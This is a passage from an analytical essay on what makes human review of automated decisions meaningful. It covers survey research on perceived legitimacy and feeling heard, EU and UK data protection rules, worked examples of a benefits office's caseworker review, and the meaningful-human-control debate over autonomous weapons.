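| Program, with neither | −26.39 |
| People | −8.72 |

The overseer made the most difference in serious matters. Compared with notification alone, an overseer added about 19 points for parole and 13 for health services, but only 2 for potholes, a difference that was not statistically significant.

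The descriptions mentioned that the organisation had hired an overseer but not what the overseer did. The result might therefore seem to favour the strong form of the dignity argument, in which a human presence is enough. But respondents may have assumed that the overseer did something useful. And if people saw a human decider as a mark of respect in itself, one would expect the decisions made entirely by people to rate highest, whereas they rated below the program with an overseer. (Different respondents rated the two kinds, so the comparison is not exact.)

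Waldman and Martin also found a concern similar to the worry about data shadows. When a decision relied on general data from people's online browsing instead of data gathered for the purpose, ratings fell by 8 points if a program decided and by 23 if a person did. Respondents evidently did not think that a human decider made up for the use of such data.

The results for companies were different. *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) reports nine surveys about decisions such as hiring and insurance claims. In one with 520 respondents, an overseer lowered ratings by 6.49 points compared with notification alone, while a right to appeal to a review board raised them by 4.54. It is unclear why an overseer would help a government but harm a company. The two studies asked about different decisions, and people may trust a company's overseer less.

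An appeal gives people a chance to be heard, so this result fits the weak form better. However, people may just like having a second chance to win. The average rating of decisions with bad outcomes was −4.07 in a survey that mentioned no safeguards and 17.89 in another where people could appeal. For good outcomes, the averages were much closer, at 33.23 and 35.83. Someone who valued being heard for its own sake might have welcomed the appeal whatever the outcome.

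The difference of 22 points also overstates the effect of an appeal, because it comes from two separate surveys. Within the second survey, an appeal added 8.33 points compared with notification, while a bad outcome subtracted 27.43. Respondents in all these surveys judged imaginary decisions about other people, and the samples were not nationally representative.

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied how a city might detect illegal holiday rentals. They interviewed 21 people who let out their homes, then ran an experiment with 223 participants. Participants thought that a human working with an AI system was more able and more benevolent than a fully automated process. The human seemed to affect perceived fairness through ability and integrity, not benevolence, so people may want a competent and honest human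 more than a kind one.

Earlier comparisons were inconclusive. Yurrita and colleagues cite two studies that found no significant difference in perceived fairness between full automation and a human working with AI. But *Legit or Not?*, a student thesis by Sanchez Velez (2025), found that its 164 participants considered automated decisions by Dutch local government less legitimate without human oversight.

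### Feeling heard

Research on emotional support bears more directly on the claimant's complaint that nobody listened. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) separated who wrote a message from who the recipient believed wrote it. Messages written by AI made people feel more heard than those written by humans, but people felt less heard when they believed a message came from AI. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), the two effects roughly cancelled out when the labels were accurate, and people felt equally heard by AI and humans.

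*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports that people rated the same advice as more empathic when they thought a human had written it than when they thought AI had, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Advice labelled as the joint work of a human and AI scored no higher than advice labelled as AI's alone. An office that tells claimants "a caseworker reviewed this automated decision" may therefore not seem much more empathic to them.

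*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) found that people preferred to receive empathy from a human even though they rated AI's responses as more empathic. This may mean that people want more from a human listener than well-chosen words. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) describe the wider evidence as conflicting, with some studies finding that social behaviour from AI feels unfulfilling and others finding that it draws meaningful responses.

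### Feeling respected and being respected

These experiments cannot establish which arrangements respect people, because someone can feel respected without being respected. Bygrave gives the example of a person who uses a bank's automated service to find out what loan they could get and is pleased with the offer. The program left out some details of their life that would have qualified them for a larger loan on better terms, but they don't feel wronged because they don't know this.

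Conversely, a caseworker may read a claimant's statement carefully, look for any rule that would help, and reply politely, but the claimant may still be furious at losing the money. The surveys of company decisions suggest that outcomes strongly influence how people judge a process.

Feeling respected can differ from being respected, because the feeling depends on what the claimant believes, while respect depends on what the decider did. An office can easily change what a claimant believes. A warm letter thanking claimants for their statements would make many of them feel heard, even if nobody had opened the statements. *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation* (2024) criticises theorists for a related mistake, treating public acceptance of automated decisions as if it made those decisions legitimate.

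Feelings still deserve some weight. Humiliation is a harm in its own right, and claimants who expect nobody to read their statements may stop sending them. Bygrave suggests a compromise for the legal test of whether an automated decision significantly affects someone. The person's own perception counts, but its weight depends on whether many other people would consider it reasonable.

The research on feeling heard also raises a difficulty for the weak form. If a human matters only for what they do, and software could consider a statement, change the decision and write a good reply, it is unclear why a human should be required. Corrêa and colleagues would answer that empathy is distinctly human because AI lacks emotions. But a caseworker who feels nothing, reads carefully and is open to persuasion seems to give claimants what they asked for. Anyone who wants to require a person must therefore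 explain what a person's consideration includes that the software's processing does not. One possible answer is that a person can know from experience what it is like to run out of money, though not every caseworker does.

### Is the worry out of date?

Crootof and colleagues report that the legal scholar Tal Zarsky has called the view that automated decisions treat people as mere machines "neo-Luddite" and "anachronistic". Zarsky suggests protecting dignity by assuring people that the process is precise, effective and free of discrimination.

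This is partly right. Bygrave himself thought that being judged by a machine might be an insult only in some circumstances, such as when people had no reason to expect it. Expectations change, and few people now feel demeaned when a computer approves a card payment. Respondents to the survey on government decisions evidently did not object to automation itself, since they gave automated decisions about potholes a slightly positive average rating of 1.88, compared with −13.49 for parole.

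The charge is much less convincing against the weak form. A claimant who says "you never read my statement" has the same grievance however familiar computers become, and an assurance that the system is 99 percent accurate does not address it. The principle is also older than office computers. The constitution of the German state of Bremen, adopted in 1947, places human beings above technology and machines. Celeste and De Gregorio, who interpret Europe's rules on automated decisions as a kind of "digital humanism", open with that line.

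### Careless officials and worse decisions

Human officials can treat people as objects as thoroughly as any computer. In Kafka's *The Trial*, which writers on automated decisions often invoke, a man never learns the charge against him, though every official is human. A caseworker with ten seconds per file treats claimants as interchangeable because there is no time to do otherwise.

This is a serious objection to the strong form, since the hurried caseworker may still make the final decision. Under the weak test, the caseworker and the machine both fail, which is the right result. An office therefore cannot secure dignity just by hiring people. If reading a statement and replying takes nine minutes, and the office allows three, it has to find more staff or make fewer such decisions.

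Dealing with a person can still be valuable, and not everyone gets to do so. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for the advantage of dealing with people, who can use discretion and respond to context, instead of automated systems. If the benefits office gave a human hearing only to claimants with lawyers, the others could reasonably feel that the office respected them less.

Attention can also be unwelcome. A claimant may have to tell a stranger about an illness or a debt in order to be heard, and some would rather have a computer handle the matter. Crootof and colleagues accept that protecting dignity in one way may have to be balanced against other harms, including other harms to dignity.

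One such harm is a worse decision. A false accusation of fraud is degrading, and a claimant might gladly give up a hearing for a lower chance of being accused. Whether claimants face that choice depends on what the reviewer can do. The caseworker in the benefits office can only release claims that the system has flagged, so review cannot add wrongful stops. Even when only 1 percent of flags were wrong and the first caseworker's overrides added errors overall, wrongful stops fell from 10 to 6. The public, not the claimants, bore the cost of the extra mistakes.

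The conflict arises where a reviewer can make things worse for the person. For example, an American judge who overrides a recommendation to release a defendant may detain someone who would have caused no trouble, leaving that defendant worse off for having received human attention.

Under the weak form, an official could reduce this conflict by hearing everyone but departing from the system's recommendation only when someone provides relevant information the system lacked. The strong form rules out this limit because the final judgement must be the official's own. Its supporters must therefore accept any extra errors the official makes, which is easier to defend for a decision to kill than for a decision about late paperwork.

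People could also choose whether to accept an automated decision. Bygrave points out that the 1995 directive allowed countries to let people object to automated decisions instead of banning them. An opt-out fits an argument about dignity because it leaves the person some control. But people can use it only if they know it exists, and a claimant who fears annoying the office may not dare to.

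## One review, several purposes: what the law asks for

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits solely automated decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Stopping a social benefit, for example, has a legal effect. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions. An organisation may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

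If someone is meaningfully involved before a decision takes effect, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. If nobody is, and the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person affected can afterwards obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

This has an odd result for dignity. Article 22 gives people a right to be heard only when no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. When an office hires a competent caseworker, its decisions fall outside the article, and claimants need another law to require the caseworker to hear them. Benefit claimants often have one, because administrative law commonly gives people a hearing, but a rejected job applicant may not.

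### What counts as involvement

The EU's data protection authorities explained the rule in guidelines last revised in 2018. A reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, and a "token gesture" is not enough. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), also cites an Austrian ruling that organisations must train and instruct reviewers not to accept the system's results uncritically.

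In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank whose staff almost always follow the score therefore cannot avoid Article 22 by having them sign each decision.

Counting agreements is the wrong way to apply this ruling. In the benefits office, a perfect caseworker would approve 900 of the 1,000 flags, because 900 are right. The EDPS describes an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95 percent of cases. To tell whether the officers followed them uncritically, an auditor would have to find out what they did when they had a reason to disagree.

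Regulators have an easier task when no one reviewed the decisions. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000, partly for breaching Article 22 and partly for telling drivers too little about these decisions. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software automatically deactivated drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers' ratings were too low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were deactivated. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that a human should have looked at these decisions first. The authority did not have to decide how good that review should have been. Uber has appealed.

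The advice closest to the benefits office also comes from the Netherlands, where a minister asked the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, about software that selects tax returns and benefit claims for manual checks. The authority's reply, *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), allows agencies to select cases this way without a special law, provided they guard against discrimination and an official then meaningfully assesses whether there should be consequences. The official must know how the selection works and how it influences the final decision. If the computer alone decides that consequences will follow, the agency needs a specific legal basis.

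A routine check does not normally count as a significant effect, even if it takes some of the claimant's time or makes a mistake more likely to be found. Automatically storing or sharing the flag for other uses readily counts as one. The benefits office could therefore use its system to select which files to open, but it would need specific legislation before passing the flag to the housing department.

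### Which rules apply in December 2026

According to Rijo's October 2026 account, Article 22 still applies in its original form. The EU's data protection authorities read it as a ban that binds organisations whether or not anyone complains. The European Commission later tried to change that reading.

Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have generally permitted significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

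The regulator's explanation of "meaningful" is still a draft. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published it for consultation on 31 March 2026 in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. The consultation closed on 29 May, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to the government's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On 13 November the regulator still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

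Under the draft, a reviewer should assess every decision while they can still affect it, taking into account the data and factors behind it. They should understand the system's logic and limitations, and have the discretion and authority to change the decision. The organisation should record how they were involved. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as review.

The draft could affect DWP, which automatically approves some Universal Credit advances. The ICO lists both approving and refusing a benefit as decisions with a legal effect. If DWP's system evaluates a claimant's data before approving an advance, the approval would seem to be a solely automated decision, even though a person makes every refusal.

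Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is mainly about design. The provider of a high-risk system, such as one that a public authority uses to grant or withdraw benefits, must build it so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months for such systems, so an office should look up the amended timetable before assuming that Article 14 already applies.

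California's rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules apply only to businesses, so a state benefits office would not have to follow them.

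The most detailed standards have no legal force. The EDPS's 2025 report offers no legal interpretation, and its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (May 2026) is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its final guidance in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) describes it as requiring manageable workloads, genuine authority and monitoring of override rates. The authority's own *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) presents it more modestly, as examples and questions to help organisations.

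### What each requirement contributes

Six requirements recur across these texts. Each helps with at least one of the three purposes, but meeting a requirement does not show that the purpose has been achieved.

| Requirement | Where it appears | Purpose it serves | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the decision | Article 22 guidelines, AI Act, California, ICO, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens | All three | Whether the reviewer uses it, and uses it well |
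| Competence | Article 22 guidelines, AI Act, California, ICO, EDPS | Catching errors; accountability | Whether the reviewer can tell wrong flags from right ones |
| Information | Article 22 guidelines, California, ICO, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens | Catching errors; accountability; dignity, if it includes the claimant's statement | Whether the reviewer reads it and is open to it |
| Timing before the decision takes effect | ICO, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens | Catching errors before they do harm; dignity | How good the review is |
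| Records | ICO, EDPS | Accountability; evidence about errors | Whether the recorded reasons were the real ones |
| Performance indicators | EDPS, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens | Catching errors | Accountability and dignity |

Most of the requirements help to catch errors, but no binding rule makes an organisation show that its reviewers reduce them. The EDPS checklist comes closest, suggesting that institutions track how many errors reviewers detect and how often they override the system. However, a caseworker who overturned every flag would have a perfect detection rate. The EDPS also wants institutions to measure how oversight affects the quality of decisions, but this would expose the caseworker only if someone counted the correct flags they overturned.

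The EDPS adds that an institution should not put into production a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm. The benefits office's system, with 100 wrong flags a month, might well be such a system. If so, the office would have to improve it before asking how good its caseworker is.

For accountability, the requirements provide for a reviewer who understands the system and a record of what happened. They do less to ensure that the stated reasons are the ones that led to the decision. The EDPS asks for clear evidence that decisions can be traced to their grounds, and the Dutch authority wants reviewers to be able to justify accepting an output as well as rejecting it. A caseworker who approved a flag and only then found an acceptable reason for it could satisfy both. The table also includes no forum, although Article 22 gives some people the right to contest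 a decision and the EDPS asks for accessible appeals.

Dignity gets the least testing. Under Article 14, oversight aims to reduce risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights". That aim covers dignity, which is in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but the abilities the article lists all concern the system and its output. The Dutch authority goes further, arguing that human discretion may protect dignity and that reviewers should have room to consider individual circumstances and sometimes contact the person. In its example, software marks a warehouse worker as underperforming for clocking in late, and the reviewer notices that the worker had a dental appointment that day. But none of the six requirements obliges anyone to reply to the person or tests whether a good reason would have changed the reviewer's mind.

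### Red, amber and green

The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 to examine how meaningful involvement works in recruitment, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*. It published its findings on the same day as its draft guidance. Many employers used software that scores applicants for suitability. Most believed the software only supported their decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected candidates themselves.

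The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concluded that employers were in practice making solely automated decisions. Employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on candidates' scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review low-scoring candidates.

In the ICO's case study, a tool rates each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can see everyone's answers and was trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates, reviews some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions. The decision about a successful candidate in the same round may have had meaningful human involvement.

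The manager has the same authority, training and information in every case, so an inspector who checked only those things would find nothing wrong. But the manager handles applications differently, so there is no single answer to whether this employer has meaningful human involvement.

The manager's habit also determines which errors they can catch. They may notice that a green candidate is unsuitable, but they will miss a good candidate whom the tool rated red. The employer may never learn of that mistake, because nobody finds out how a rejected candidate would have done the job.

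The ICO wants meaningful involvement for every candidate, for fairness and consistency, and it sets no condition about how accurate the scores are. Its conclusion would therefore stand even if red ratings were almost always right, in which case concentrating on the other candidates could be the best way to catch errors in limited time. In effect, the ICO is asking for something close to individual attention, though it does not use that term.

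Employers may openly make solely automated decisions if they apply the safeguards in Article 22C, which include telling people about the decision and letting them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff in which 37 percent reported automating rejections entirely. An employer who does this knowingly can offer the safeguards. The employer in the case study believes that a manager is reviewing everyone, so the red candidates are likely to get neither a review nor the safeguards.

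### Where the purposes conflict

If the caseworker reviewed only the 300 least certain flags, each would get more time. If that raised the correction rate to 60 percent, the month's remaining errors could fall from 80 to about 63. But the other 700 claimants would lose their payments without anyone considering their cases individually.

Where an organisation reviews only a sample of decisions, the EDPS recommends more scrutiny for those with high risk or low confidence, but warns that errors affecting people outside the sample may go unnoticed. Under the ICO's stricter draft, ad hoc spot checks are not sufficient, because unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement.

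Under the ICO's position, the office can still review selectively, but the 700 stops are solely automated decisions and need the safeguards. If these decisions use health data, as disability benefit decisions generally do, the office would also need the claimant's explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises the decision on grounds of substantial public interest. In the Netherlands, the office would need a specific legal basis. Selective review therefore has to meet more legal requirements, even where it catches more errors.

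Accountability requires a record of who changed what, but the record can discourage reviewers from changing anything. When Poland introduced its system for profiling jobseekers, staff were told in the handbook that the system recorded every change. One adviser recalled a trainer warning them not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". The Dutch authority, which describes this case, reports that staff rarely overrode the system because they feared punishment for errors.

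The authority's advice on this point is hard to follow. It wants organisations to let reviewers disagree without punishing them for mistakes, but it also says that reviewers may face consequences for incorrect decisions. The two are compatible if organisations respond to honest mistakes with feedback or more training, and punish only reviewers who don't do the job. Reviewers would need to know this in advance and believe it.

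The EDPS checklist could create a similar problem. It calls for analysis of every override but suggests auditing only a sample of all decisions, for example 10 percent. In the benefits office, someone would examine all 60 of the first caseworker's overrides but only about 94 of their 940 approvals. A caseworker who wanted to avoid scrutiny would have a reason to approve doubtful flags.

Examining overrides and approvals at the same rate would remove this incentive but make it harder to measure the effect of review. At 10 percent, the office would examine only six overrides a month, too few to tell whether most overrides were right. It could instead examine every override and keep the results out of individual appraisals, at least until it had examined a comparable number of the caseworker's approvals.

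DWP hides the model's flags from staff, which may help to catch errors but makes the decision harder to explain. An employee who doesn't know that the model flagged a case cannot tell the claimant why their case came up for review. The Dutch authority advises that the official should know how the selection works and how it affects the outcome.

DWP could reply that the model plays no part in the employee's reasoning, so there is nothing about it to explain. That is a reasonable answer about the refusal, but the claimant may also want to know why DWP chose to check them rather than a neighbour. An office could reconcile the two aims by having the caseworker record a provisional decision before seeing the score. The EDPS suggests auditing whether this order works better.

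The EDPS also recommends masking sensitive data that a reviewer does not strictly need, which protects privacy and may reduce prejudice. But a claimant who missed an appointment because they were ill may want the caseworker to know about the illness. The office could hide such details by default but show anything the claimant chose to include in their statement.

### Three versions of the benefits office

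We can now apply the tests together to three versions of the office, each with the same 1,000 flags and 150 hours of a caseworker's time. In all three, the caseworker reads the file and any statement with an open mind in every case they review, and replies before a payment stops. They understand the system, can override it without penalty, record their real reasons, and may have to explain them to a tribunal. The versions differ in which files the caseworker reviews and how accurately they judge them.

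| Version of the office | Catching errors (100 without review) | Accountability | Dignity (individual attention) | Meaningful under the ICO's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every file; the caseworker overturns 40 wrong flags and 20 right ones | Pass: 80 errors | Pass | Pass | All 1,000 decisions |
| Only the 300 uncertain files, with 30 minutes for each | Pass: about 63 errors | Pass for 300; fail for 700 unless someone else answers for them | Pass for 300; fail for 700 | 300 decisions |
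| Every file; a careful caseworker who is right 85 percent of the time | Fail: 150 errors | Pass | Pass | All 1,000 decisions |

The ICO's draft criteria give the same result as the test for individual attention in every row, but a different result from the test for catching errors in the last two. A caseworker who adds 50 errors a month can fully meet the criteria by being trained, having authority and considering the relevant data. Under the same criteria, an office that leaves far fewer errors has no meaningful involvement in most of its decisions.

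Making fewer errors would not help a review meet the ICO's standard either. The reviewer who cut errors to 20 studied only the system's scores, so it is doubtful that they took into account the data behind the decisions.

Counting errors equally is also unfair to the careful but less accurate caseworker. They leave only 15 wrongful stops, compared with 60 under the ordinary full review and about 58 under selective review. Most of their mistakes are wrongful payments (135). If a wrongful stop is more than about three times as bad as a wrongful payment, this caseworker leaves the least harm of the three. Below that ratio, selective review leaves the least. The office has to decide how to weigh the two mistakes before it can say which version best reduces harm, and complying with the law doesn't settle that weighting.

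Only full review by the more accurate caseworker passes every test for every claimant, but it leaves 17 more errors than selective review. An office that chose it would be accepting those extra errors to give everyone a hearing, and it should be able to defend that choice to the people those errors affect.

### Dividing the purposes among people

One person does not have to serve every purpose. The office could ask a specialist to review the 300 uncertain flags, a second caseworker to read statements from the other 700 claimants, and a manager to answer for the stops that nobody reviews. The Dutch authority suggests a similar arrangement, a "team-in-the-loop", for work where no single person can master both the subject and the algorithm.

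If 140 of those 700 claimants send a statement, reading and answering the statements at nine minutes each takes 21 hours. The specialist then has 129 hours for the uncertain flags, or almost 26 minutes each instead of 30, which is a small reduction in exchange for hearing everyone who has something to say.

The second caseworker would need the authority to continue a payment, or claimants would not get a real hearing. The office would also have to tell claimants about each stop in advance, for instance two weeks ahead, so that they had time to respond in writing. For these 700 claims the second caseworker would be a switch, because a payment would stop unless the caseworker intervened.

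The other 560 claimants would have had a chance to respond, but nobody would have considered their circumstances. Some will have had nothing to add. Others may have been too ill to write or may not have understood the letter, and a caseworker might most want to notice these people. Under the ICO's draft, all 560 decisions would remain solely automated. The office could telephone claimants it already knows are vulnerable, though that would take more of the specialist's time.

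The manager's role is the easiest to create on paper, but a manager can answer for the unreviewed stops only if they know, or can quickly find out, why the system made each one, and if a tribunal can question them. They can also explain things that a caseworker cannot, such as why the office bought the system and where it set the threshold for certainty. The Dutch authority says an organisation should not leave responsibility for the whole process with its reviewers. The EDPS likewise wants organisations to investigate the causes of failures instead of looking for a scapegoat.

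The second caseworker should preferably not report to whoever has to meet the office's savings target. In experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre, which the EDPS describes, 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests. A caseworker with full authority to continue payments may rarely use it if everyone knows the office is short of money.

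Another way to share the work is to have two people review the same case. The EDPS recommends this for decisions with legal effects, such as the withdrawal of funds. Both reviewers decide independently, and someone more senior may have to settle their disagreements.

This could help a great deal in the benefits office. Suppose two caseworkers each overturn 40 percent of wrong flags and 2.2 percent of right ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would disagree about roughly 87 claims a month, including many that needed more attention. If a senior colleague settled every disagreement correctly, only about 36 errors would remain, nearly all wrong flags that both caseworkers had approved.

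These are favourable assumptions. The two caseworkers would need 300 hours between them, not counting the senior colleague's time. With only 150 hours, each would have four and a half minutes per file and would probably catch fewer errors. Colleagues with the same training are also likely to make some of the same mistakes, as Michigan's examiners did when they averaged claimants' wages.

Shared review can make it less clear who should answer for a decision. The Dutch authority sees an advantage in not making one reviewer solely responsible, because the work is stressful. But a claimant needs someone who can explain the whole decision, which neither reviewer can do if each assumed the other had checked the wage records. The office could make the senior colleague answerable for disputed cases and one of the two caseworkers answerable for the rest, and tell them so before they decide.

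## Tracking and tracing: the conditions developed for weapons

The tests so far concern what a reviewer does with individual cases. The debate on autonomous weapons has produced a standard that applies to the machine together with the people who design, deploy and operate it. Having someone review each decision is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet this standard.

### A phrase and three objections

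Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons policy, was the first to use the phrase "meaningful human control", according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous weapon systems international law and meaningful human control*. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out that British military doctrine was less clear than the UK government's promise, made in March 2013, that its weapons would always remain under human control. The doctrine described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. It said that letting the aircraft fire without asking anyone would be "only a small technical step", and legal if its software properly assessed what the law of war requires. Somebody would still set the aircraft's mission, but Article 36 did not consider this enough control.

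It asked instead for control over each attack, with three requirements. The operator and the planners need information about the target area, the reason for suggesting each target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. An operator must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. One attack may include several targets, but control is no longer meaningful if the weapon makes a series of attacks that each need fresh thought.

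The phrase soon spread without the words "individual attacks". *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that people might now mean control over whole weapon systems, their critical functions, or single attacks. Governments could therefore endorse the phrase while still disagreeing about what should be built.

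Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out to supply the missing theory. They identify three objections to autonomous weapons that the phrase was meant to answer:

- **Unlawful harm.** Robots of the near future will not be able to tell combatants from civilians, or judge whether an attack is necessary and proportionate, so using them may lead to more war crimes.
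- **The wrong of machine killing.** It is wrong in principle for a machine to control whether a human being lives or dies, however advanced the machine is.
- **Responsibility gaps.** A weapon may cause a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

The three objections roughly match the three purposes of oversight: catching errors, respecting dignity and making someone answerable. The last match is the loosest, because moral responsibility is not the same as accountability. If one standard met all three objections, separate tests might be unnecessary.

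Governments are still negotiating rules for lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reports that the treaty's expert group agreed on possible elements of a future agreement in September 2026. The group characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

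In November the member states met in Geneva and agreed to spend two more years "elaborating" a possible accord. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they did not commit to binding rules, although the UN Secretary-General had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them.

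### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven begin with the free will debate over whether people can be responsible for actions that have causes such as genes, upbringing and circumstances. Compatibilists believe they can, and this view suits a theory of control over machines. If responsibility depended on a special human power to escape causation, handing any decision to a machine might remove responsibility for it, and if nobody were ever responsible for anything, there would be none to preserve.

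Early compatibilists thought a person was responsible for an action if it came from their own desires. But someone who takes a drug because of an addiction also acts on a desire, and we may excuse them. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza therefore set conditions on the process that leads to an action, which they call its mechanism. A person has guidance control over an action if the mechanism responds to reasons and is the person's own.

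A mechanism responds to reasons if, in a wide enough range of circumstances, it lets the person recognise strong reasons for or against an action and act on them. Suppose someone with agoraphobia sees an injured stranger in the street. They agree that they ought to help, but the phobia keeps them indoors. They recognise the reason but cannot act on it, so they lack guidance control.

A mechanism is the person's own if they have taken responsibility for it. They must see that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for those effects, and they must have suitable evidence for both beliefs. A person acting on desires implanted by brainwashing does not meet this condition, but someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin does, because they know how the coin works and chose to rely on it.

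A person can have guidance control without having had an alternative, like Jones in Frankfurt's example. We test for it by asking whether the deliberation that actually led them to act would have responded to a strong reason not to.

Fischer and Ravizza wrote about mechanisms inside one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to tools, drawing on philosophers who hold that human thinking can extend beyond the brain. When a commander uses an autonomous weapon, the mechanism that leads to the attack includes the commander, the operators, the sensors and the software. The rest of the argument depends on this step, which turns conditions on a person's decision-making into conditions on a weapon and the people around it.

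### Tracking

"Responding to reasons" is harder to define when part of the mechanism is a machine, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on the theory of knowledge in Robert Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* (1981).

The traditional philosophical definition of knowledge as justified true belief gets some cases wrong. Suppose you are watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final, and Federer is about to win. You go to make coffee. When you come back, Federer is serving for the match, so you turn off the television and conclude that he is the champion. But rain had stopped play while you were in the kitchen, and you came back to a recording of last year's final between the same players. Play later resumed and Federer won. Your belief is true and you had good reason for it, but you did not know that he had won.

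Nozick's account explains why. A person, S, knows a proposition, P, only if:

1. P is true.
2. S believes P.
3. If P were false, S would not believe it.
4. If P were true, S would believe it.

Your belief fails the third condition, since you would have believed the recording even if Federer had lost. The fourth condition requires that you would still believe P if circumstances changed but P remained true, so it is not redundant when P is already true. A belief that meets the conditions tracks the truth, as the mercury in a thermometer tracks the temperature.

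The same conditions can apply to a system that someone relies on for information. Suppose a commander uses one to find out whether there are children near a target. The system tracks whether children are there if it would report them whenever they were present, and only then. A system that always reported "no children" would not track this, even though it would be right about every empty site.

A weapon's behaviour must respond to the relevant human moral reasons as well as to the facts, because a weapon could detect children perfectly and still fire. If the presence of children is a decisive reason to call off the attack, the weapon must call it off. If the people near the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, who might be lawful targets, the reasons change and so should the weapon's behaviour.

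The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts. It combines Fischer and Ravizza's responsiveness to reasons with Nozick's conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that the behaviour must respond "demonstrably and verifiably", however many devices and layers of software separate a person from the final effect.

### Right for the wrong reason

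A system can have an excellent record without tracking what matters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies and got every new picture right. It did this by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not. It would have classified a husky photographed in snow as a wolf.

To find the fault, a tester has to separate each animal from its usual background by showing the classifier huskies in snow and wolves on grass. More pictures with the usual backgrounds would never have revealed it. The classifier tracks wolves only if it would recognise them in a wide variety of settings and would not mistake other animals for them.

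A weapon that identified enemy trucks by the desert track they drove on might hit only enemy trucks for months, then hit an ambulance that took the same route. Tracking also concerns cases that a system could meet but has not yet met, which its error rate does not cover. Testers therefore need to know which features the system responds to, or to vary those features deliberately.

Tracking does not require perfection. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that systems based on probabilities can meet the condition, but somebody has to decide how reliable they must be for the purpose. Limiting where a system operates can also keep it away from situations it would handle badly. For instance, a gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship far out at sea has far fewer distinctions to make than a drone over a city.

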